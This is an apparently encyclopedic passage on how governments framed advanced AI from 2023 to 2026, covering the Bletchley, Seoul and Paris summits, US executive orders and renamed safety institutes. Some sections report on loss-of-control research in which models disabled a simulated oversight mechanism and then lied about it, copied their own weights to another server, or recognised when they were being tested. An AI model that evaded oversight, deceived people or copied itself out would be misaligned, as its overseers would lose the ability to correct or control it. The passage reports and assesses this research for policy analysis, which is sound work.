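# How governments framed advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

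## What does it mean for a government to frame AI?

Since 2023 governments have described advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in several different ways. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. By 2025 the United States and several other governments spoke mostly of economic growth and competition with rivals. In 2026 the language of risk and the language of growth and competition appeared together. The US government set up a voluntary review of unreleased models in June, and in September President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

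A technology can be dangerous, profitable and useful to an enemy at the same time, and a government still has to decide which of those facts to emphasize and what to propose about it. Scholars of communication call that choice framing.

In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) defined framing as selecting certain parts of a subject and making them "more salient", that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A full frame defines a problem, names a cause, passes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. Entman's example was American news coverage during the cold war, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression, and recommended American support for the other side.

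Entman cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky as evidence that frames affect choices. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the first programme was described as certain to save 200 people, 72 percent chose it, compared with 22 percent when it was described as leaving 400 people to die. The effect is large, but the subjects read only one paragraph and heard no opposing argument. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone.

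His four parts fit the first sentence of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it Trump credits America's lead in AI to the talent of its industry and to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The problem is the possible loss of that lead. The cause is regulation, which Trump's next sentence blames on the previous administration. Trump makes the moral judgement through his choice of words, describing regulation as something that would "stifle" innovation and using "refuse" to present inaction as resolve. The implied remedy is to leave developers alone.

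The sentence doesn't mention what a model might do. Entman thought that omissions can guide an audience as much as inclusions, and this omission is large. But the order's next paragraph mentions "new national security considerations", so the sentence alone is poor evidence of how the whole order frames AI.

Five frames cover most of what governments said about AI in these years.

| Frame | What counts as the problem | Who is responsible | Remedy it suggests |
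|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-risk | Severe or catastrophic harm from the most capable models, including loss of control | The companies that build those models | Testing before release, shared safety research, limits on dangerous systems |
| Innovation | Growth and competitive advantage lost to regulation | Regulators and the politicians behind them | Fewer rules, more investment, faster adoption |
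| Security | Hostile use, crime, cyberattack, rivalry between states | Criminals and foreign adversaries | Cyber defence, prosecution, export controls |
| Public-interest | Unequal access, threats to rights and jobs, environmental damage | Companies and states that keep the benefits or pass on the costs | Help for poorer countries, protection of rights and workers |
| Product-and-content | Harmful outputs and bad effects on users | The provider of the service | Duties on providers for what their services produce |

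Official texts rarely use only one frame. The Bletchley signatories also mentioned human rights, the digital divide and "pro-innovation" regulation. Texts differ mostly in what they put first, what they repeat, and which problem they attach a specific duty to.

### Frontier models, testing and control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 may no longer count as one in 2026. The Bletchley signatories defined it by comparison with "today's most advanced models", which is precise enough for a declaration but not for a law. Lawmakers and officials have since tried two firmer tests. One is based on the number of calculations used to train a model. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in September 2026. According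 to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally covers any system whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications).

Order 14409 defines a "covered frontier model" by its capability in cyber operations rather than by the number of computing operations used to train it. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold with the help of a classified benchmark. Although a count of training operations is easier to verify, it is a weak indicator of danger. The benchmark is a better one, but outsiders cannot check it.

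In pre-deployment testing, a government body examines a model before its public release. The developer gives officials access, and they try to find out what harm the model could do, such as breaking into a computer network. The developer learns the result while it can still change or delay the model. The framework in Order 14409 would let companies give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. Companies may decline, and the order states that the section on the framework does not authorise a compulsory licence.

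Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human control and regaining control is hard or impossible. An example would be an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps) that copied itself onto outside computers and kept running after its operators tried to stop it. A criminal using a model to write malicious software is not an example, because the criminal remains in charge.

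### A product or an agent?

Two assumptions about what AI is lie underneath the frames, and governments seldom state either.

On the product view, AI is a tool, and either its maker or its user is responsible for the harm it causes. The argument that AI is a "normal technology" falls under this view. The resulting policies are the ones already used for cars and medicines, namely liability, technical standards and rules on particular uses. Liability makes the responsible party pay after something goes wrong. A court or regulator finds who was at fault, and the next manufacturer takes more care.

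The agent view holds that an AI system may act towards ends that nobody gave it. If that is right, correcting harm after it happens is much less effective. The harm could begin during training or testing, before there is a customer who could sue or a product to recall, and a court cannot undo irreversible harm. People who hold this view therefore want limits on building and releasing systems. The Sanders and Casar bill is one of the clearest examples. According to The Standard, the House version would bar companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning covered systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. The bill would also ban systems that surpass people in most fields or could disempower humanity, with up to 20 years in prison for some reckless breaches. Congress has not passed it.

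The choice of frame matters because each one makes the other's remedies look wrong. A halt to training punishes everyone for harms that have not happened if AI is a product, while liability rules could come too late to help if it may be an agent.

A security frame can rest on either view, which makes it the hardest of the five to interpret. Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. Here the offender is a person and AI is the tool. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) lists among them controls to ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". In this case the model itself may be the intruder. Both texts address break-ins, but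 prosecuting people who use AI to hack does nothing about break-ins by the model itself.

Some people want remedies from both views. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a roadmap from Leadership Now Project, an American business leaders' group, that combines liability rules with mandatory incident reporting and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Combining them seems reasonable when we don't know which view is right.

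### How to detect a shift

A frame is part of what a government says, while an instrument is what it does: a law, an order, an institution, a budget, a test or an agreement. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, offers practical advice for comparing the two, which is to name the statute, rule, budget line or contract clause that will enforce each recommendation and say who can invoke it. Five kinds of evidence help with this, but each can mislead.

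The wording of official texts is the easiest part of a government's framing to collect, and also the easiest to change. Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), is an unusual legal instrument because its main content is a frame. A week earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, but the order uses "super intelligence" for whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, at least until Congress adopts another definition. The law firm Arnold & Porter said that the order changes no statute and puts no obligation on private parties.

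Word counts can be badly misleading when an agency retitles an old web page. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, first published its web page on AI in June 2017. By September 2026 the page had a new title, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017). A search that relied on the original publication date would wrongly suggest that NIST used the term nine years before the president did.

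A government can also change its policy but keep its old language. The first sentence of Order 14409 could have appeared in any White House statement from 2025, but later in the order Trump tells security agencies to measure what unreleased models can do. Strategies also promise more than governments deliver. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), which compares AI strategies from thirteen African countries and the African Union, warns that such documents often contain goals beyond the state's near-term capacity.

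The names and remits of institutions look more solid. The US AI Safety Institute, which sits within NIST, has had three names. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, as SSTI noted, adjusted its priorities. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* preserves the earlier version of the sentence that sets out the centre's main task. The new version changes only the centre's name and replaces "AI systems" with "SI systems". On this evidence, only the first renaming came with a new remit.

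The Pentagon's AI office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, with a promise that existing programmes would "continue uninterrupted", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. Power can also move without any change to an office's name or remit. In October 2026 the White House was planning to bring over three senior officials from CAISSI, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited a report by The Information.

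Binding rules are stronger evidence, provided they bind somebody. An executive order directs federal agencies, and Order 14409 creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. A later president can undo an order, as Trump did with Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, which CounselStack's copy of the US Code dates to 30 October 2023. Statutes last longer, but a law may stay on the books after the thinking behind it has changed, so its existence is weak evidence of present policy or enforcement.

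A government's spending shows priorities that are missing from its speeches, but large figures need careful reading. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes Stargate, which Trump announced in January 2025, as a 500 billion dollar public-private partnership with OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. That total does not show how much the government itself would spend. Order 14409 directs officials to find out whether existing grant programmes have spare money for AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities.

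The tests a government has run are perhaps the best evidence of how it frames AI, because they require staff, time and access that a press release does not. NIST's entries include a joint pre-deployment test with the British institute, under the American body's first name, and an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, under its second. Newer entries include one on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August 2026. The American body evidently kept testing after it dropped "safety" from its name. The sequence may show a turn from safety towards watching a rival, but the public sees only the tests that an institute publishes, and classified benchmarks don't appear on any public list.

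### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

These are the main dates for the summits, Washington and London. The White House lists the steps it took in 2025 in *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) and *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
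- 1–2 November 2023: The first AI summit produces the Bletchley Declaration.
- November 2023: Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute.
- May 2024: Governments meet again in Seoul.
- January 2025: Trump, back in office, signs an order reversing Biden's AI policies.
- February 2025: Paris hosts the third summit, and Britain renames its body the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
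- July 2025: Trump issues America's AI Action Plan.
- December 2025: Trump signs an order against differing state laws on AI.
- February 2026: New Delhi hosts the fourth summit.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Order 14409, with its voluntary review of frontier models.
- 23–24 September 2026: Sanders and Casar introduce their bills to ban superintelligence.
- 29 September 2026: Trump signs Order 14434 and, with six companies, the White House Accord.
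- 4 October 2026: Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports the creation of a White House task force on AI.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress.

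## Why did Bletchley and Seoul speak of catastrophic risk?

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try, in November 2022, and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May hundreds of AI experts signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the signatories ran the companies building the models, so ministers could hardly attribute the warning to ignorance of the technology or dislike of the industry.

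The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, studied the future risks of frontier AI from April to September 2023 and drew on more than 50 experts, as it explained in a paper for the UK government (2023). In public, the government still put growth first. In June, while the study was under way, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), opened his *PM London Tech Week speech* by saying that Britain had to act quickly if it wanted to remain one of the world's tech capitals.

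### Sunak's case for acting on an unlikely risk

By the autumn of 2023, Sunak was putting the risks of AI before its opportunities. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), given at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, he said that the easy speech would have been about opportunities. He spoke first about chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and last about the "most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity loses control of AI completely through what he called "super intelligence". He used the term roughly as researchers do, not in the sense it has in Trump's 2026 order.

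Sunak argued that leaders had a responsibility to act even if catastrophe was unlikely. He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over it and that some experts thought it would never happen. But the consequences would be very serious if those experts were wrong, and the biggest developers were themselves warning of the risk. People buy insurance for the same reason, since a small chance of an enormous loss can justify some expense now, though the argument doesn't establish how much.

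Rishi Sunak's proposal was modest. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said, because a government couldn't write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand. Instead, the state would learn to test models itself, since companies should not be "marking their own homework". He had already put 100 million pounds into a taskforce for this work, and he announced that an AI Safety Institute would continue it. Through testing, the government could learn what a model was able to do, but it gained no power to stop a release.

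In the same speech, Sunak promised almost a billion pounds for a supercomputer and a further 100 million to speed up AI research on previously incurable diseases. The comparison is rough, because hardware costs more than researchers and government would share the computer, but the largest AI sum he named that day was for building capacity. He saw no conflict between building capacity and safety. "The future of AI is safe AI," he said, and he expected a lead in safety to bring jobs and investment to Britain. Catastrophic risk, the subject of the speech, was also part of his pitch for industry.

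The government published its risk analysis on the same day. It had three parts, including a discussion paper on capabilities and risks and a report that drew on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, went to outside reviewers such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and carried a notice that it was not official policy. A forum post, *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI”*, reproduces its main passages on loss of control. According to the paper, many experts thought that losing control of AI was a real possibility and could be permanent. For the result to be catastrophic, the paper said, AI systems would also have to gain or be given some control over things like military or financial systems. The paper concluded that this "remains a hypothetical and hotly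 disputed risk".

The officials were careful, and Sunak mostly repeated their caution. In 2023, the evidence that an AI system might escape human control was mostly argument and expert opinion. The change since 2022 was that more people, and more prominent ones, took the argument seriously.

### What the signatories agreed at Bletchley

Six days after the speech, governments met at Bletchley Park. The declaration they endorsed is less alarming than its reputation suggests. The UK government's text of it begins with "enormous global opportunities" and the use of AI already under way in housing, transport, education, health and justice. The governments then discuss the risks of those everyday uses and call a long list of issues, including human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and data protection, "critically important". Frontier AI appears in the fourth paragraph. Reporters understandably focused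 on it. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*, for example, quoted the line about catastrophe and did not mention bias or privacy.

The signatories adopted, almost unchanged, the definition of frontier AI that British officials had already used in their own papers. They extended it to narrow AI, which does one kind of task, where it could cause comparable harm. A program for designing molecules might qualify.

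They saw two ways such models could do damage. Somebody could misuse a model on purpose, or there could be "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means that a system pursues what people want from it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the summit, describes a small experiment in which alignment failed. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Going to the coin and going to that spot had looked identical during training, so the researchers could not tell from the agent's success which one it had learned.

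The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration were "especially" concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier systems might amplify disinformation. They were concerned because people did not fully understand what these models could do and therefore found it hard to predict. The declaration uses the word "catastrophic" once and does not use "extinction" or "superintelligence". Its phrase "issues of control" is much milder than Sunak's talk of losing control completely.

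The signatories agreed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and other measures. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities. These terms are not binding. The signatories "affirm", "encourage" and "resolve", and they note that national approaches may differ. They set no inspections, penalties or deadlines, though they hope to meet again in 2024.

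The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. New Zealand signed in October 2024. Some people had wanted Sunak to leave China out, but he replied that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, found the breadth of this consensus "tremendously heartening" and thought it revealed more room for agreement than people usually perceive. That may be too generous, because a text that imposes no duties is easy to sign, and one that covers growth, rights, bias and bioweapons gives governments with different priorities reasons to support it. The list of signatories is good evidence that governments would accept the language of catastrophic risk, but much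 weaker evidence that they feared a catastrophe.

### The objections

Before the summit opened, critics complained that talk of catastrophe was crowding out attention to the harm AI was already doing. Experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* thought there was too much focus on speculative risks. The Oxford engineer Lionel Tarassenko objected on mathematical grounds in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023) that extrapolation is very inexact and its results are often no better than random. After the declaration came out, Rashik Parmar, who headed the British computing society BCS, told ITPro he was pleased that it included disinformation, which he considered more pressing than speculation about existential risk. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh, who welcomed the declaration, warned that work on frontier risks must not distract from the harm that many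 present systems do to vulnerable communities.

The organisers answered that they were covering both present harms and catastrophic risk. Sunak had promised that the new institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, and the declaration included a paragraph on rights and privacy. But the critics had a point, because the signatories' agenda for joint work covered only frontier risk: shared scientific evidence, risk-based national policies, testing tools and a research network. For bias and privacy, they welcomed the efforts of existing international bodies. Whether this neglected present harms depends on how well those bodies were doing, which the declaration does not cover.

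Tarassenko's objection supports less than he seems to have intended. If nobody can forecast what AI will do in ten years, confident predictions of safety are as doubtful as confident predictions of disaster. This is a reason to measure models as they appear, which is roughly what Sunak proposed.

A second complaint was that the companies had too much influence on the agenda. Sunak had cited their warnings as a reason to act, and defining the frontier by today's most advanced models puts the few firms that make them at the centre of the discussion. He replied that government testers would check the companies' work, but the testers needed the companies' permission. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, and Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the British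 institute that access. I know of no stronger evidence from the period for the critics' view, though it concerns the companies' influence over testing more than over the agenda.

Some people also complained of being left out. Amanda Brock of OpenUK, which represents open technology in Britain, asked for the open-source software and open data communities to be included. The British chair claimed a "broad and inclusive discussion" in the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), yet open-source developers had an obvious stake. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) warns that nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities once it is released, and calls for open discussion of the risks and benefits. Attendance by states was also narrow, with three countries from Africa and two from Latin America.

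### Seoul added two more goals

South Korea and Britain held the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, mostly online. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed on a short declaration, which the UK government published as the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals", and wrote about digital divides, linguistic and gender diversity, and the environment. They repeated that frontier developers have a special responsibility, but did not mention catastrophic harm.

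At Bletchley, governments mentioned innovation and developing countries in a text whose agenda was frontier risk. In Seoul, they gave these topics their own headings. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer statement, which appears in full in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Of the statement's thirteen numbered paragraphs between the preamble and the closing section, six are about safety, four about innovation and three about inclusivity. This partly reflects the new co-host. The Korean science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, promised to share his country's successes with low-power AI chips, and the ministers encouraged the use of such chips.

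The summit's title had changed as well, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Seoul Summit, and the leaders already looked forward to an AI Action Summit in France. Joe Biden was still president and Sunak still prime minister, and both their governments backed the Seoul texts. Trump would not return to office for another eight months, so a change of government in Washington cannot explain why the agenda began to widen, though it may explain what happened later.

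The ministers at Seoul still addressed the worst cases, and their safety paragraphs are more exact than anything in the Bletchley text. They replaced "catastrophic" with "severe" and described two capabilities that could make a model severely dangerous. One is giving meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons. The other is a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human approval. "Propensity" refers to what a model tends to do, whoever is using it, so the ministers had moved some way towards the view that AI may act as an agent. Their examples of severe risk do not include cyberattack, which was one of the chief worries at Bletchley and later the basis of the American threshold of 2026.

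Ministers also wanted to identify thresholds. A threshold is a capability judged in advance to be too dangerous without safeguards, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Each new model would then be tested for it, and if a model reached the threshold, its developer would have to add safeguards that reduce the risk, or hold the model back. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* announced that countries had agreed to develop such thresholds together. The ministers' statement is more tentative. In it, they "recognize" their role in identifying thresholds and express "the ambition" of developing proposals before the French summit.

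China took part in the ministerial discussions in Seoul but did not sign the text. Brazil and Ireland, which had both endorsed the Bletchley declaration, did not sign either. Mexico signed for the first time, and New Zealand signed before it had joined the Bletchley declaration. The Seoul text had nearly as many supporters as the vaguer Bletchley one, but it had lost the support of China, the most important rival of the United States.

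### The companies' promise

Companies made the firmest statements in Seoul. On 21 May, sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more organisations had joined by February 2025. The first sixteen included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A Chinese firm could evidently sign even though its government did not join the ministerial statement.

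ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google just promised to halt AI development* quotes the central terms. Each company would assess the risks of its frontier models before and during training and when deploying them. It would set thresholds at which a risk became "intolerable". If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Before the French summit, it would also publish a framework explaining these steps.

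Taken literally, the companies' promise goes further than anything the governments signed, since it covers development as well as release. A company that kept it would have to abandon a valuable model while its competitors continued. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments, and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough, even though Sunak had objected to companies marking their own homework. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary promises were enough, it replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

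The companies did produce safety policies. At the time of Bletchley, Ó hÉigeartaigh found that those of six leading companies lacked important detail. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they had much in common, including tests for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and conditions for halting development. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. The documents have improved, but a published condition for halting is weak evidence that a company would halt.

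### The report that came out of Bletchley

The International AI Safety Report has stayed closer to the Bletchley summit's original purpose than anything else the summit produced. In his October speech, Sunak had proposed that a panel of experts, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, write a report on the state of AI science. An interim edition came out in time for Seoul. The first full report followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, chaired by Bengio and with contributions from more than 100 experts. The British institute still provides part of the report's secretariat.

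The International AI Safety Report recommends no particular policy, and the governments that nominate its advisory panel do not control the text. It aims to help officials with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Sunak had raised the same difficulty when he asked how anyone could write laws for a technology that nobody fully understood.

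In the 2026 edition, loss of control means that AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control". Some experts, they report, take outcomes as severe as human extinction seriously, and others find them implausible. In their account three things must come together for it to happen:

- a system must be capable of undermining human control;
- it must have a propensity to use that capability, because somebody told it to or because it is misaligned;
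- people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity, for instance with access to cloud computers and permission to run code.

The paper concludes that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas. It relies on research published before December 2025, so this judgement applies to that year's systems. More evidence was available by then than British officials had in 2023. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. One model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to a new server. Models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested, so good test results are weaker evidence of safety.

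It is uncertain how much these experiments prove. The researchers built scenarios that encouraged misbehavior, and the models that misbehaved usually failed in basic ways or got caught. A real loss of control would require many such abilities to work together over a long period. Still, the experiments changed the dispute. In 2023 people disagreed about whether a model would ever do these things, and by 2026 they disagreed about whether it could do them well enough outside a laboratory to matter.

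The second edition is also narrower than the first. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to avoid repeating the work of a new UN scientific panel, and cites the Bletchley Declaration for its focus on frontier AI. The summits, meanwhile, were covering a wider range of subjects. The advisory panel's membership had also changed. Every country that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 is listed as nominating members except the United States, although many of the report's writers work at American universities.

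Two ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, hoped that shared understanding would build trust, encourage adoption and help AI bring "prosperity for all". His Indian counterpart, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called safety and security critical priorities and tied them to inclusion and fair access to computing power. Neither mentioned catastrophe or loss of control, though the chapter that discusses human extinction begins about seventy pages later.

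## What changed at the Paris and New Delhi summits?

France held the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to the White House. President Emmanuel Macron called it the AI Action Summit, and by action he mostly meant investment and adoption. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the summit's themes as innovation and investment, culture, environmental sustainability, and access to AI for everyone, including people in poorer countries. France brought in more than a thousand people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries. The larger attendance made agreement harder but suited a host looking for investors.

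France announced that it had secured commitments of more than 109 billion euros over the next few years. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said the Commission would add 50 billion euros to the 150 billion that European companies and investors had pledged. Macron also promoted French nuclear power to an industry short of electricity. Americans might need to "drill baby, drill", he said, but in France "we just plug baby, plug". All these sums were pledges, so they are better evidence of the hosts' priorities for the summit than of future spending.

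At the Paris summit, discussion of safety moved largely to the side events. Some of the roughly 100 side events dealt with loss of control, and Yoshua Bengio, whose *International AI Safety Report* had come out about a week earlier, spoke at many of them. CSIS found that many of the companies that had made safety promises in Seoul had kept them, but none presented its safety framework in Paris, where they showed new products instead.

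### The Paris statement

The signatories set six priorities in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). They wanted to widen access to AI, keep it "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and encourage innovation without letting a few firms dominate the market. They also wanted to shape its effects on work, make it sustainable and coordinate international governance.

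Some of these goals came with projects. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Nigeria, founded a platform to support AI in the public interest. The International Energy Agency promised an observatory to collect data on AI's electricity demand. Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* gives its launch date as 10 April. The signatories also wanted a network of observatories on AI and jobs.

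The Paris statement covered safety in one short paragraph near the end. It said that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made. The only specific risk it named was to "information integrity", roughly meaning disinformation. At Bletchley, disinformation had come last in the list of worries about frontier AI.

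The Paris statement omits most of what made the Bletchley text distinctive. It does not mention catastrophic harm, control, cyberattack, biotechnology, safety testing or the special responsibility of developers, or use the word "frontier". It also contains none of the thresholds for dangerous capabilities that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by the Paris summit.

The statement that governments signed in Paris was mainly about digital divides, jobs, energy and rights, so it fits the public-interest frame much more than the innovation frame. Macron and the companies talked about growth.

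Reports disagree about how many signed, partly because the list changed and partly because some counts include regional bodies. The Élysée, the French presidency, numbered the countries on its first list from 1 to 58 but included Estonia twice, so there were 57. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, which makes 58. The European Union and the African Union Commission bring the total to 60, the figure in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*. Climate Action counts 61 countries plus the same two bodies, or 63 signatories. The "61 countries and regional blocs" in the CSIS analysis probably confuses the number of countries with the total number of signatories.

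Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom was on any of these lists. China was.

### Vance's argument

On the second day, JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He said that conferences on new technology tend to be "too risk averse" and that AI calls for the opposite. In the speech's best-known line, he said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*).

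He argued that AI will bring large gains in productivity, jobs, health care and national security, but that heavy rules could kill the young industry "just as it's taking off". He said restricting it now would also "unfairly benefit incumbents", the companies already ahead. He therefore called on governments to write rules that encourage the technology, and said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its companies.

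Vance's point about incumbents reverses a common argument for regulation. He said that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, left smaller firms with "endless legal compliance costs" or the risk of massive fines, and that some had blocked European users. This is plausible, because a large company can spread its legal costs over many more customers than a start-up can.

But the GDPR covers personal data, and his other example, the Digital Services Act, covers online content. Safety rules for frontier models would mostly bind the few companies able to build them, so the immediate cost would fall on incumbents. The rules could still protect those companies later by making it much more expensive for newcomers to catch up. Which effect is larger depends on how the rules are written. Objecting to "excessive regulation" doesn't help settle that, because everyone opposes regulation they consider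 excessive. The argument about competition is also irrelevant to how likely a catastrophe is. If the risk is serious enough, some protection for incumbents might be worth accepting.

Vance took the product view of AI, saying it would make people more productive and "never replace human beings". He asked governments to worry about AI only when the danger came from a rival state. He said foreign adversaries had "weaponized AI software to rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech" (transcript in Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*), and he promised to block such efforts. He also warned that buying cheap technology from authoritarian governments "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" (quoted in Hallam 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).

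Supporters saw Vance's speech as a global change of direction. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised his "permissionless innovation", the idea that developers should not have to ask the state before trying something new. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) presented the speech as an attack on the Europeans, and Vance did leave before von der Leyen spoke. Yet she and Macron both promised to cut red tape at the same summit. Macron disagreed with Vance less than the staging suggested. He argued that some regulation was necessary because people would otherwise reject AI as unreliable.

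### Two refusals

The American objection to the statement is known only secondhand. According to CSIS, the United States reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The Biden administration had signed a text with similar references in Seoul, so the American position had changed much more than the wording.

Britain gave different reasons. A spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough to address "harder questions" about national security. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* quoted a spokesperson as saying the government would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in UK national interests". Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, wondered whether the government objected to any particular passage or was "simply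 trying to stay on the good side of Trump".

The official explanation has some support. Three days after refusing in Paris, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, so it was clearly concerned about security. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, whose signatories said no more about security than that it was important and that understanding its "potential" aspects mattered. If vagueness about security was the obstacle in Paris, it no longer stopped Britain from endorsing a declaration a year later. Perhaps the simplest explanation is that Britain had several reasons for refusing in Paris, and that refusing was easier because the United States was refusing too.

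The headline of Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) could mislead readers, because the declaration was mainly about inclusion and sustainability, and safety was a minor subject. The refusal doesn't show that the two governments rejected the Bletchley agenda, although Vance's speech is decent evidence that the US did.

### Critics and defenders in Paris

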